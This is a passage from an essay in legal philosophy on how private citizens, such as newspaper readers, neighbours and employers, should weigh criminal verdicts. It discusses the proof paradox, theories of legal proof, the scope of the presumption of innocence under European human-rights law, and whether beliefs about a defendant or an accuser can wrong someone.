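Courts sometimes have to ignore evidence that is true and relevant. Ross (2022) notes that private individuals can consider hearsay and other evidence that a court must exclude. Many such rules make convictions harder to obtain. In Britain, for example, a court cannot convict a driver of speeding based only on one witness's opinion that the car was going too fast, but a friend of that witness may reasonably believe that the driver was speeding.

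Excluding evidence can also hurt the defence. Leon Chambers was tried in Mississippi for murdering a policeman after another man, Gable McDonald, had told three friends that he was the killer. The trial court kept the friends' evidence from the jury as hearsay, and the jury convicted Chambers. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1973 because the trial was unfair. Someone in the town who had heard about McDonald's admissions had good reason not to defer to the jury.

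In some cases a court must convict without finding that the evidence justifies believing in guilt. Ho gives the example of Singapore, where a court presumes that someone who possessed more than two grams of diamorphine (heroin) meant to traffic in it, unless that person proves otherwise. If the evidence leaves the person's purpose uncertain, the court has to convict. Ho thinks this damages the rule of law. The presumption also makes a trafficking conviction weaker evidence of trafficking than a reader would expect from the name of the crime.

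### Jurors who do not believe their verdict

Jurors may not believe their own verdict, though readers tend to assume that they do. In Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, which Ho quotes, a juror called Raymond, who grew up among racists, hears the trial of a rich white man accused of raping a Black woman. He can see that the evidence clearly supports guilt, but he can't shake the feeling that the man doesn't look like a rapist. He suspects that this feeling comes from his own racism, so he votes to convict without believing that the man is guilty.

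Ho doubts that Raymond really lacks the belief, since Raymond has judged that the evidence supports guilt. Either way, his case gives newspaper readers little reason to distrust verdicts. His vote follows the evidence better than his gut feeling does, so they learn more from it than from his private opinion. A juror who thinks the builder is innocent but votes guilty to get home before the weekend is much more troubling, because that vote has nothing to do with the evidence.

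### Ross on when citizens may dissent

In a 2026 paper summarised by LSE, Ross separates the intellectual norms for citizens who doubt a conviction from the moral ones. The intellectual norms require them to have inquired responsibly. Ross also asks whether dissent could still be morally wrong after such inquiry, for example because citizens owe some loyalty to institutions that punish people in their name.

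He argues that the norms for public dissent can vary considerably even among countries whose courts work well, because they depend on details of criminal procedure that the public often doesn't see. He concludes that few states have criminal processes effective enough to support any moral ban on dissent by people who have inquired responsibly.

How much an appeal adds to the evidence of guilt could depend on what the appeal court reviews. In a speech published by the Quebec Court of Appeal (2019), the province's chief justice explained that overturning a jury's verdict in Canada is difficult, and practically impossible on grounds of factual error. In an informal count of 47 jury cases that reached Canada's Supreme Court between 1975 and 2012, the verdict survived in 30. A conviction that survives an appeal on a point of law is not much better evidence of guilt than it was before. In the Netherlands,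 by contrast, an appeal court can hear the facts again and has to give reasons. Someone who doubts a Dutch conviction after such an appeal should read both courts' reasons and has to answer them. Canadian juries give no written reasons, so someone who doubts their verdict may need to read the trial transcript.

Ross's 2022 paper suggests why the quality of the process should matter. He argues that courts judge on behalf of society, and that a guilty verdict should be an effective signal to members of the public that they would agree the accused is guilty if they considered the admissible evidence themselves. If police hide evidence or defence lawyers have no time to prepare, the verdict is no longer a reliable signal, and citizens have less reason to accept it.

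Even an excellent trial process may not justify a moral ban on careful dissent. Suppose a country convicts 10,000 people a year and 99.9% of those convictions are correct. Ten innocent people are still convicted every year, and somebody has to doubt those verdicts before anyone will reopen them. A moral ban would silence both the people who were right to doubt a verdict and the people who were wrong. It would be more defensible if it covered only public accusations, such as naming somebody else as the culprit.

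### The diligent reader with bad information

The requirement of responsible inquiry is harder to apply to someone who works hard but is misinformed. Suppose a reader spends forty evenings on the builder's case. She reads 300 pages of genuine trial transcript twice on a campaign website and looks up the chemistry of petrol tests. But the campaigners have left out the day the prosecution played film of the builder's van at the warehouse gate, and she wrongly concludes that he is innocent.

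If responsible inquiry requires only honest effort, she may dissent. But that requirement does little to separate justified doubts from unjustified ones, since people who invent the worst conspiracy theories often work very hard. She knew that campaigners had chosen the pages, so a responsible inquirer in her position would have asked what happened on the missing days and looked for a summary of the prosecution's case. If she could have found one in ten minutes, she did not inquire responsibly, despite her forty evenings of effort.

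Now suppose she did look, but the court would not release the rest of the transcript and the newspapers never mentioned the film. Her doubt may be justified, even though it is mistaken. Ross's conclusion seems right about her, since a state that keeps its trial records from the public has little standing to complain that the public is misinformed. But being free to dissent doesn't make her likely to be right. She still knows that she has read only a selection of the evidence and that a jury that saw all of it convicted, so she has grounds for doubting the verdict but not for announcing that the builder is innocent.

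### The prisoners in the yard

Even if a reader defers to the verdict completely, it is unclear whether this supports an outright belief that the builder did it or only a high credence. The proof paradox, a puzzle in the philosophy of law, concerns this gap. Ross gives a version adapted from the legal scholar Mike Redmayne. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them join in a planned attack on a guard. No evidence shows which prisoner took no part.

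If prosecutors charge one of the prisoners, the probability that he is guilty is 0.99. Many people still feel strongly that a court should not convict him. Yet they would accept a conviction based on the word of a good eyewitness, who may well be wrong more than 1% of the time. If courts convicted all 100 prisoners, 99 of the convictions would be correct, a better record than the death-row and DNA studies suggest for real convictions.

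A court has to convict or acquit, but Ross notes that an individual can believe something, disbelieve it, give it a credence of 0.65 or suspend judgment. A newspaper reader can therefore say just that a given prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty. The paradox troubles readers only if they want to believe outright that he did it.

In similar cases, most people assign a high probability without forming a belief. Before the draw, someone holding a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't flatly believe that it will lose. After reading the winning numbers in a newspaper, they do believe that it has lost, although newspapers presumably misprint results more often than once in a million times.

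### Is a conviction only a statistic?

Someone who knows only that a jury convicted the builder seems to be in the same position as someone looking at the yard. If 95% of convicted people are guilty, he probably is too, though the probability is lower than in the prison case, and nothing in the headline distinguishes him from the 5% who are innocent.

The two percentages come about in different ways. If one of the attackers had stood aside, he would still have been in the yard and nearly the same statistic would have counted against him, so what he did makes almost no difference to the evidence. The case against the builder depended on petrol on his jacket and a van near the warehouse. If he had been at home asleep, there would probably have been less evidence, and the police might never have charged him. Juries are also much more likely to convict guilty defendants than innocent ones. A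 verdict is therefore normally connected to what the defendant did, and a reader can rely on it without knowing what the connection was, just as people rely on thermometers without knowing how they work.

A conviction can fail to depend on guilt, as when it rests on a confession obtained by a detective who beats one out of everyone he arrests, guilty or innocent. A conviction can also rest on a statistic. Ross mentions DNA matches, which some philosophers regard as purely statistical evidence that should nevertheless be enough to convict. If the jury had no other evidence, a reader who defers to the verdict is relying indirectly on the same statistic. So "95% of convicted people are guilty" is partly a statistic about a group and partly a summary of how well courts respond to individual cases. Theories of legal proof differ on how much the second part matters.

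### Four theories and three readers

The theories can be tested on three readers. The headline reader knows only that a court convicted the builder. The news reader has also read the three articles about the petrol, the opening speech and the verdict. The judgment reader lives in a country where judges explain convictions in writing, and has read the whole sixty-page judgment. It includes the judges' reason for rejecting the generator as an explanation, which was that the builder's employer had records showing that nobody had used it that month.

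Sarah Moss holds that prosecutors prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt only if the judge or jury comes to know that the defendant is guilty. In *Truth, knowledge, and the standard of proof in criminal law*, Littlejohn (2020) also thinks it wrong to convict on statistics alone, but grants that the theory of decisions under risk offers a strong argument for doing so. If the only evidence against a prisoner is that all but one of the prisoners in his group joined an attack, nobody can know that he joined it, because nobody can rule out that he was the one who didn't.

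The headline reader also cannot rule out that the builder was wrongly convicted. But people often know things second-hand, as they know the date of a battle from a book. If the jurors knew that the builder was guilty and the verdict reliably passes this on, the headline reader may know it too. The news reader may know it in the same way and also has some of the evidence, but has never heard of the generator and so has not ruled it out. The judgment reader can see why the judges ruled it out. If the builder did light the fire and the records are genuine, the judgment reader has the best claim to know that the builder is guilty.

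Lackey's arguments threaten this second-hand route. She argues in *Norms of criminal conviction* that a juror can properly convict without believing the defendant is guilty. If so, a proper verdict doesn't guarantee that any juror had knowledge to pass on. She also argues that knowledge isn't enough for a proper conviction, because of the rules that exclude evidence. A juror who learned of the builder's guilt from a confession the judge had excluded would still have to ignore it, but someone who read the confession in a newspaper wouldn't.

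Ho thinks the demand that a verdict amount to knowledge is a distraction. In an example from the legal scholar Michael Pardo, a jury convicts a motorist of possessing drugs that police planted in the car. The motorist also had other drugs in the car, which nobody found. Pardo considers the verdict justified, but true only by accident. Ho replies that it is false, because the charge concerned the planted drugs. When a justified verdict really is true by luck, he sees no legal objection to it. If he is right, the three readers can ask whether their evidence justifies believing that the builder did it, and leave aside whether they know it.

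On Martin Smith's account, evidence gives a claim normic support when, given that evidence, the claim's being false would be abnormal and need more explanation than its being true. If a particular prisoner turns out not to have attacked the guard, nothing needs explaining, since one of the hundred had to be innocent. But if the newspaper printed the wrong lottery numbers, somebody must have made a mistake.

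By this test, even the headline reader has support for outright belief. If the builder is innocent, something went wrong that somebody ought to be able to explain, such as a laboratory mixing up its samples or a witness lying. The news reader has a little more support, because the petrol would also need an innocent explanation. The judgment reader has more still, because the employer's records would also have to be wrong.

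The test's weakness is that abnormal things can be common. Ross gives the example of a dilapidated car, where each breakdown calls for an explanation even if the car breaks down fairly often. If a police force regularly planted evidence, each wrongful conviction would still have an explanation, but a reader who knew about the planting would be foolish to believe outright that the people convicted in its cases were guilty. Normic support may explain why believing a verdict differs from believing that a lottery ticket will lose, but readers also need to know that the verdict is probably right.

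Ross argues that a guilty verdict is appropriate only if the admissible evidence would make it rational to believe fully in the defendant's guilt. Following the philosopher Lara Buchak, he points out that people who are 60% confident that a friend lied do not blame the friend 60% as much. People blame someone when they believe that person did wrong. By contrast, a government can reasonably quarantine someone who has a 50% chance of carrying a deadly disease, and nobody expects that person to apologise. Ross thinks that a court that convicted people without evidence that supported belief would be managing risks, not holding anyone to account.

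One objection is that institutions don't have to follow the rules for individual minds. Ross imagines a school that must award a prize for a "beautiful" recital at every competition, even if no member of the panel thought any of them was beautiful. Courts could likewise give guilty verdicts when no judge or juror believed the defendant was guilty. Ross accepts that they could, but thinks such verdicts would seem hollow to the people in whose name the courts gave them.

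Ho also connects conviction with justified belief. On his account, judges must ask whether *one* would be justified in believing the accused guilty, given the evidence before the court and within the legal rules, rather than whether they believe it themselves. Of all the theories, this gives the headline reader the most direct reason for belief. Apart from exceptions like the Singapore presumption, a conviction means that a court found the evidence would justify anyone in believing the accused guilty. By Hardwig's principle, a reader with good reason to trust the court could believe it too.

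But the reader has to trust that this court did its job, and the headline gives no evidence that it did. Someone who follows the news coverage is not always better placed. The articles about the petrol come from the same trial, so they add less than they seem to, and an article reporting that two scientists have criticised the test would be a reason to conclude only that the defendant is probably guilty. Someone who reads the judgment can check for some kinds of failure, and would have noticed if the judges had not mentioned the generator.

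Many philosophers also think that rational belief requires more evidence when being wrong would be worse. Ross takes no side, and mentions a large study in which people's willingness to say that somebody "knows" something did not vary with the stakes. If these philosophers are right, the same three articles may justify the news reader in telling a colleague that the builder did it, but not in refusing the builder a job.

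Probabilists think it is a mistake to look for something beyond high probability. David Enoch, Talia Fisher and Levi Spectre ask how many more murders and assaults we would accept so that guilty verdicts could count as knowledge. Some people who are very probably guilty will commit more crimes if courts acquit them because the evidence is the wrong kind. David Papineau suggests also changing the practice of blame, so that people may blame someone on statistical grounds. Ross replies that this would be a radical change, and that Papineau hasn't explained whether a serious wrong should require more confidence than a minor one.

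Papineau's proposal doesn't require readers to claim more than their evidence supports. A probabilist would tell the headline reader to hold a credence of about 0.95 in the defendant's guilt and use it in decisions. This avoids a problem with believing each conviction outright. Someone who believes that each of a hundred convictions is right seems committed to believing that all of them are. But if each has a 95% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all hundred are right is about 0.6%. Even with only fourteen convictions, it is more likely than not that at least one is wrong.

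Guilt can be highly probable and still open to reasonable doubt. According to *Reasonable Doubt, Robust Evidential Probability and the Unknown* (2023), reasonable doubt remains unless one may presume that nothing relevant has been overlooked. Whether one may presume this depends partly on evidence about how reliable the person who weighed the case is. A news reader who works out a 95% probability from the petrol and the van alone can't presume it, because three short articles leave out most of a trial. The headline reader sees none of the evidence and depends entirely on the jury to have considered everything. The judgment reader can see some of what the judges considered.

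These differences justify treating the readers differently. The headline reader should usually say that the builder probably did it. Theories that allow this reader to believe it outright assume that the court worked as it should, and the reader has no particular evidence about that. The news reader should normally say the same, perhaps with a little more confidence. The judgment reader may often believe it outright, as long as the reasons deal with the defence's best point and no specialist has challenged them. Even then, the belief may prove premature. The judges in Perugia explained their 2009 conviction of Knox and Sollecito in more than 400 pages, and an appeal court acquitted them both less than two years after the verdict.

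## Whether the presumption of innocence binds private opinion

Weeks before the jury reaches a verdict, a newspaper reader may have good reason to think that the builder probably lit the fire. If the reader says so at work, somebody is likely to object that the builder is innocent until proven guilty. People who object treat the presumption of innocence as a limit on what everybody may think, or at least say, but in law it applies to far fewer people.

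### What jurors have to do

*The presumption of innocence and its role in the criminal process* (Ferguson, 2016) describes the best-known English case on the subject, the murder trial of Reginald Woolmington. The judge told the jury that once the prosecution had proved that Woolmington caused the death, the law presumed murder unless he satisfied them that it was something less, such as an accident. In 1935 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was wrong and quashed his conviction. The prosecution has to prove guilt, so the builder does not have to prove that the petrol on his jacket came from a generator. If the jurors cannot tell where it came from, and the other evidence leaves them with a reasonable doubt, they must acquit.

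Jurors also may not count the charge as evidence. The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that the presumption warns them to put aside any suspicion from the arrest and the formal charge. This is hard because prosecutors drop many weak cases, so a charge is in fact evidence of guilt.

Jurors still have a good reason to ignore the charge. Prosecutors charged the builder partly because of the petrol, so a juror who treated both as evidence of guilt would count the petrol twice. A newspaper reader who knows only about the charge can treat it as evidence, but it adds little once the reader learns what evidence the prosecutors had.

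*Jurors' Presumption of Innocence* (Scurich and John, 2017) tested whether people acting as jurors ignore official suspicion. Participants thought a suspect significantly more likely to be guilty if a detective had referred the case to the district attorney, or if prosecutors had formally charged him, than if someone had merely named him. An instruction to presume innocence lowered their estimates. Their starting beliefs also predicted their verdicts even after controlling for their final confidence in his guilt. This extra influence is hard to justify, because a juror's final confidence should already reflect everything the juror knows.

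Before a trial has finished, five times as many British adults tend to assume the defendant is guilty as tend to assume innocence, according to the YouGov poll. The larger group is closer to the facts, since Spencer's model suggests that about 72% of defendants in American jury trials are guilty. But that figure only supports believing that a defendant is probably guilty, not assuming guilt.

Ferguson stresses that the presumption of innocence reflects a decision about how the state should treat people it suspects, and is not a prediction. Most defendants plead guilty or are found guilty, so as a prediction it would usually be wrong. Ferguson compares it with the age of criminal responsibility, which is 15 in Norway. A Norwegian prosecutor who could show that a particular 14-year-old was fully mature still could not bring a case, because the rule reflects how Norway has decided to treat children.

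Ferguson describes Laudan's argument that jurors do not have to suppose that the defendant is factually innocent. When the trial begins, they have no grounds for supposing this because they know nothing about the defendant, and they know that prosecutors usually have a reason for bringing a case. They only have to accept that nobody has proved anything yet. If Laudan is right, a newspaper reader told to "presume innocence" has no duty to believe that the defendant is factually innocent, because even jurors have no such duty.

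### What officials may say

Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights requires that anyone charged with a crime be "presumed innocent until proved guilty according to law". The European Court of Human Rights applies this to other public officials as well as to judges and jurors. In 1995 it ruled against France because senior police officers had told a press conference that Patrick Allenet de Ribemont, whom they had just arrested, was one of the instigators of a murder. An investigating judge later discharged him.

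The protection continues after an acquittal or a successful appeal. Duff (2013) notes in *Who Must Presume Whom to Be Innocent of What?* that a court may not refuse an acquitted defendant's claim for legal costs on the ground that he has failed to establish his innocence. The leading case on the period after a trial is *Allen v United Kingdom* (2013). An English jury had convicted Lorraine Allen of the manslaughter of her baby son, and the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2005 because new medical evidence might have changed the jury's mind. The government then refused her compensation. The European court held that officials must not treat a person in her position as though she were in fact guilty. But it found that the British courts had not done this, since they had decided only that her case did not meet the test for compensation.

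Parliament later made that test stricter for England and Wales. A person whose conviction has been quashed now receives compensation only if a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that they did not commit the crime. Victor Nealon, who spent 17 years in prison for attempted rape, and Sam Hallam, who spent more than seven for murder, both failed to get compensation after the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions. In *Nealon and Hallam v United Kingdom* (2024), the European court held by twelve votes to five that this did not breach the presumption of innocence, because refusing to pay them did not amount to calling them guilty.

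Such a refusal is weak evidence of guilt, though a newspaper reader could easily read more into it. Hardly anyone could prove their innocence beyond reasonable doubt, even if they were at home asleep when the crime happened. If officials refused every guilty applicant and 95 of every 100 innocent ones, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so it would raise the odds of guilt by only about 5%.

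Countries also differ on when the presumption ends. In Britain and the United States, it ends with the jury's verdict. Lawyers in much of continental Europe treat a conviction as final only after the defendant has used up or given up all ordinary appeals. Under Italian law, Amanda Knox was still presumed innocent of murder after both of her convictions for it, since neither became final.

Article 6(2) imposes duties on states and their officials, but not on the builder's neighbours, his potential employers or newspaper readers. It doesn't apply directly to private newspapers either, although governments may restrict what they print to protect a trial.

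### A rule for trials or a duty between citizens

Some lawyers think that the presumption of innocence has no bearing on private life. Colb (2002), in *Allen Iverson and the Presumption of Innocence*, defended this view after prosecutors charged Iverson, a basketball star, with three felonies. The charges did not lead to a conviction. Iverson's coach and general manager had said that he should be "presumed innocent". Colb replied that jurors need the presumption because they can take away someone's freedom. Other people do not have that power and may consider evidence that a judge would exclude.

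Her best example is a man who called the emergency services to say that Iverson had threatened him with a gun. It would make no sense to ask him to presume Iverson innocent, since he was reporting what he said had happened to him. If his account was true and he had withdrawn it in court, he would have committed perjury. So not everyone can have a duty to presume innocence until the verdict.

Colb also says that the public may presume a defendant guilty until better evidence appears, partly because few of the people whom prosecutors charge are innocent. That justifies a high credence in guilt, but an outright belief based only on the charge would have the same weakness as the belief that a particular prisoner in the yard attacked the guard. Much of Colb's argument is about what the American Constitution allows. People have a constitutional right to believe many things that their evidence doesn't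 support, so the lack of a legal duty to presume innocence doesn't show that they have no moral duty to do so.

Duff thinks there is a moral duty of this kind, and that it helps to explain the legal one. He distinguishes several presumptions of innocence. Courts presume that defendants are innocent until the prosecution proves its case, and prosecutors presume that citizens are innocent until there is enough evidence to justify a trial. Citizens owe each other a more general presumption, based on a modest trust. For example, if someone asks a stranger for directions and the stranger backs away or produces a weapon, the reaction is insulting because the person asking did nothing to justify suspicion. Locking a car is not insulting, since the lock obstructs only people trying to steal it.

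Suspicion can weaken this civic presumption without ending it. Duff accepts that a court may ask people awaiting trial for reassurance, such as bail, provided that it treats everyone facing the same kind of charge alike. But locking someone up before trial treats them as a person who can't be trusted at all. Duff thinks this infringes the presumption even when it is necessary, and that the state then owes the defendant compensation.

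Duff's civic presumption covers how people behave but not what they believe. A man who thinks his neighbour committed a crime may feel hostile, end their friendship or stop doing business with him. Duff says these responses don't breach the presumption, though he doesn't say they are always right. Painting accusations on the neighbour's house or keeping him out of public places would breach it. So even Duff's account, which is much broader than the legal one, does not cover a reader's private opinion about the builder.

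Critics of this broad account doubt that trust can unify everything it covers. Whether someone committed a crime last year and whether he will commit one next year are different questions that call for different evidence. Expecting strangers to obey the law makes life more pleasant, but the critics deny that anyone has a duty to expect it. They also worry that if the presumption covers everything from police interviews to manners in the street, it will protect suspects less in the police station, where they most need it. They would rely on civil liberties to protect people from the state and on defamation law to protect people's reputations from other citizens.

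*The Juror, The Citizen, and The Human Being* (Clark, 2013) describes the presumption as a "moral discomfort device" that makes jurors feel the weight of convicting someone. Feeling that weight can make jurors and their communities morally stronger. Someone reading about the builder convicts nobody and so bears little of that weight, which means Clark's argument gives readers no direct reason to change their opinion. It is more relevant to someone about to post the builder's name online with the word "arsonist", because the post could do him serious harm.

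### A neighbour, an employer and a journalist

What someone may believe, say and do about the builder are separate matters. Before the verdict, a neighbour who has read that prosecutors charged the builder might reasonably be 70% confident that he lit the fire. On every account described here, the neighbour may hold that opinion and stop lending the builder tools. Telling the whole street that the builder did it is harder to defend, because it claims more than the neighbour's evidence supports and could ruin the builder's business if he is innocent.

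The accounts have different implications after an acquittal. In the example of 100 defendants, the neighbour's credence should fall only to about 0.28. Duff argues that citizens should nevertheless stop treating the builder as a suspect, because the court acquitted him in their name and it would be inconsistent of them to go on acting as if the question were open. Duff also rejects giving such people a lasting status of "suspected though not proved guilty". Defendants have to put up with suspicion only because it ends with their trial. The neighbour may keep a credence of 0.28 but should welcome the builder back to the residents' meeting.

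Duff's critics reply that a criminal court decides only whether to punish someone, and that another body may look at the same facts for a different purpose, as when a licensing office refuses an acquitted person a gun licence. They seem right about an office that examines the evidence for itself and applies its own standard, as the civil jury did in the Simpson case. Duff's objection is stronger against an office that refuses people merely because they were once charged.

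An employer has to take risks into account, and can do so without believing that someone is guilty. Suppose a storage firm would lose £2 million in a fire, and there is a 1% chance (an invented figure) that the builder would burn down its warehouse if he burned down the last one. The table shows the expected loss from giving him the keys, ignoring the small chance that an innocent builder would start a fire.

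| When he applies | The employer's credence that he lit the first fire | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | 0.70 | £14,000 |
| After an acquittal | 0.28 | £5,600 |
| After a conviction | 0.95 | £19,000 |

An employer who looked only at the money might refuse him in all three cases. Before the trial, the firm could reduce the risk by giving him work away from the warehouse, much as a court can attach conditions to bail. After an acquittal, either the firm that hires him or the builder, who may be innocent and out of work, has to bear the remaining £5,600. Duff does not say that a private firm must hire him, and a single firm's refusal can be reasonable. But if every firm in the region made the same calculation, he would be unfairly shut out of ordinary working life, which is close to the kind of exclusion that Duff condemns.

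After a conviction, the employer may treat the builder as guilty. Duff thinks the civic presumption should return once the builder has served his sentence. It would then concern only future crimes, so nobody would have to believe that he did not light the fire. Duff accepts that this trust will sometimes be misplaced and that other citizens must bear the risk. A shopkeeper should serve the builder like anyone else. Duff is more willing to let people be excluded from activities that are not essential to ordinary life and carry special dangers. On that basis, a firm might refuse to make a convicted arsonist its night watchman but have no good reason to refuse him a job in its canteen. In Britain, the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 also lets many people leave old convictions out of applications for ordinary jobs.

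A journalist covering the trial writes that prosecutors "allege" that the builder lit the fire, to make clear that the court has not yet accepted the claim. After an acquittal, Duff's critics would let journalists argue that the jury was wrong if they have facts to support this. In England, if the builder sued a newspaper for libel, it would have to prove on the balance of probabilities that what it said was substantially true. An article with new evidence about the fire would be easier to defend morally than one that repeated the prosecution's case under the headline "The man who got away with it".

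A journalist who calls a convicted defendant an "arsonist" is claiming that the defendant committed the crime. "Convicted of arson" reports only the verdict, so it is accurate even if the jury made a mistake. The difference hardly matters for most convictions, but "convicted of arson" is better when the verdict is contested.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Some philosophers think that a secret opinion about the builder could wrong him even though it can't make him lose a job. They call this doxastic wronging. In Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, a man with a drinking problem has been sober for eight months. He comes home from a reception smelling of wine that somebody else spilt on his sleeve, and his partner concludes that he has started drinking again. Basu thinks he could reasonably want an apology for the belief itself, not just for the look on her face.

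In another of Basu's examples, a department store's security guard sees a customer leave and comes to believe that she stole the handbag she is carrying. He hates his employer and doesn't care about theft, so he does nothing and tells no one. Basu holds that he has still wronged her, because people owe each other a certain way of relating, in thought as well as in action. Sherlock Holmes, for example, offends the people he meets, even when his deductions are correct, because he treats them as objects to study and predict.

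The builder's case differs from most of these examples. Readers are not close to him in the way the partner is close to the recovering drinker, and a careful reader judges him by reports of what he did. Basu's argument applies better to someone who thinks the builder is guilty because he "looks the type" or because of where he comes from.

The main objection is that belief should follow evidence, and moral considerations do not change what the evidence supports. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, agree that the partner may have done something wrong, but suggest that the wrong lies in something related to the belief, not in the belief itself. Perhaps she should have asked for an explanation first, or she blamed him too quickly. They then change the story so that she never believes outright that he has been drinking, and the smell of wine only raises her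 credence from 0.1 to 0.8. He would still be hurt, for much the same reason.

This creates a problem for anyone who thinks that beliefs can wrong people. If a credence of 0.8 also wrongs the man, and the evidence supports 0.8, then morality requires the partner to be less confident than her evidence warrants. Basu and the philosopher Mark Schroeder avoid that conflict for outright belief by arguing that a belief needs more evidence to be justified when the moral stakes are higher. But a credence requires no minimum amount of evidence, so their solution doesn't work for credences.

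Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, replies that only beliefs can wrong people in this way. Someone who believes that the man has been drinking has stopped asking whether he has, while someone with a high credence may still be asking. Quanbeck thinks that the partner would not owe him an apology if she had said that the stain made drinking likely but that she was keeping an open mind.

Quanbeck's other argument builds on Buchak's point that people blame someone when they believe that person did wrong, not merely when they think it likely. Quanbeck adds that a belief, unlike a credence, can itself amount to blame, and that blaming people without good grounds can wrong them.

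This may not answer Enoch and Spectre. People sometimes check things they already believe, such as whether they locked the front door. A reader could likewise believe that the builder lit the fire and still read the appeal judgment carefully. If so, the wrong is refusing to look at further evidence, which is one of the related faults that Enoch and Spectre already accept. Quanbeck could answer that a person who is really still asking hasn't fully formed the belief. The disagreement is then about what belief is, and an example about spilt wine is unlikely to settle it.

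Either way, the advice for a newspaper reader is similar. Someone who has read only the prosecutor's opening speech should not treat the matter as settled, because the defence has not yet spoken. A reader may still have a high credence in guilt if the evidence supports it. Quanbeck also accepts that a reader may have to believe that someone is guilty once the evidence is clearly incriminating and more inquiry is unlikely to change anything.

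This is the closest thing to a private presumption of innocence, but unlike the legal presumption, strong evidence would override it even without a trial, and an acquittal would not automatically restore it. If the judge excluded a voluntary, detailed confession that a reader had seen in full, the reader would not wrong the builder by still believing it.

People close to a defendant may owe him more than strangers do. Quanbeck thinks that a husband can wrong his wife just by starting to wonder, on weak evidence, whether she is unfaithful. By the same reasoning, the builder's brother should be slower than a stranger to suspect him. But Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff argue that friendship does not require people to take a pill that would make them think better of their friends than the evidence suggests (described in Basu 2018, *Can Beliefs Wrong?*). The brother can pay for a lawyer, visit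 the prison and listen to the builder's account without deceiving himself about the petrol.

### Believing an accuser

Arguments about the presumption of innocence are often fiercest after a woman has accused a man of sexual assault, when calls to believe women seem to conflict with calls to presume him innocent. Gardiner (2026), an epistemologist, writes that people commonly respond to such cases by putting the chances of guilt at fifty-fifty and asking where the woman's evidence is. Gardiner finds the question striking, since the accuser's account is itself evidence, just as a witness's account is in court.

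A denial is weak evidence of innocence, because guilty people usually deny accusations too. The accused person's denial is therefore a poor reason to put the probability of guilt at 50%. Suppose that 80 of every 100 accusations of a certain kind are true, that nine in ten guilty people deny them, and that every innocent person does. Then 72 guilty people and 20 innocent people deny the accusation, so a denial lowers the probability of guilt only from 80% to 78%. The 80 is invented, and the right figure for a real case may be lower or higher, but the denial won't change it much.

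None of this conflicts with the legal presumption. Dorf on Law's *The Difference Between Presuming Innocence and Presuming Victim Perjury in Acquaintance Rape* (2018) explains that jurors have to acquit unless the evidence, including the accuser's testimony, convinces them beyond reasonable doubt, but they do not have to presume that any witness is lying. When a man reports being robbed at gunpoint, the police normally take his word at first, show him photographs of possible suspects and look for evidence that confirms or refutes his account.

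In *#BelieveWomen and the Ethics of Belief*, Bolinger distinguishes trusting a speaker from being sure that what the speaker says is true. She imagines a screen that shows the true temperature in Death Valley 74% of the time and a random number the rest of the time. Someone who sees it show 80 degrees might become about 74% confident that it is 80 degrees there. That person believes the screen in one ordinary sense without being certain of the temperature. Bolinger argues that people owe accusers this kind of trust unless they have a specific reason for doubt, and that this trust leaves room for an investigation.

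Bolinger also explains why accusers can feel insulted when somebody mentions the presumption of innocence. The presumption is about what to do before there is any evidence, so a person who brings it up just after hearing an accuser's account seems to imply that the account isn't evidence, even if they don't mean to.

Ferzan (2021), in *#BelieveWomen and the Presumption of Innocence*, denies that becoming more confident in what a woman says counts as believing her. Ferzan thinks a legal system may therefore be unable to promise accusers belief, though it can treat them with respect as sources of knowledge. If she is right, a reader who puts the probability at 78% hasn't yet followed the slogan. If Bolinger is right, the reader may already have. On either view the reader can say "I think she's probably telling the truth" without calling the man a rapist, and a juror who thinks the same must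 still vote to acquit.
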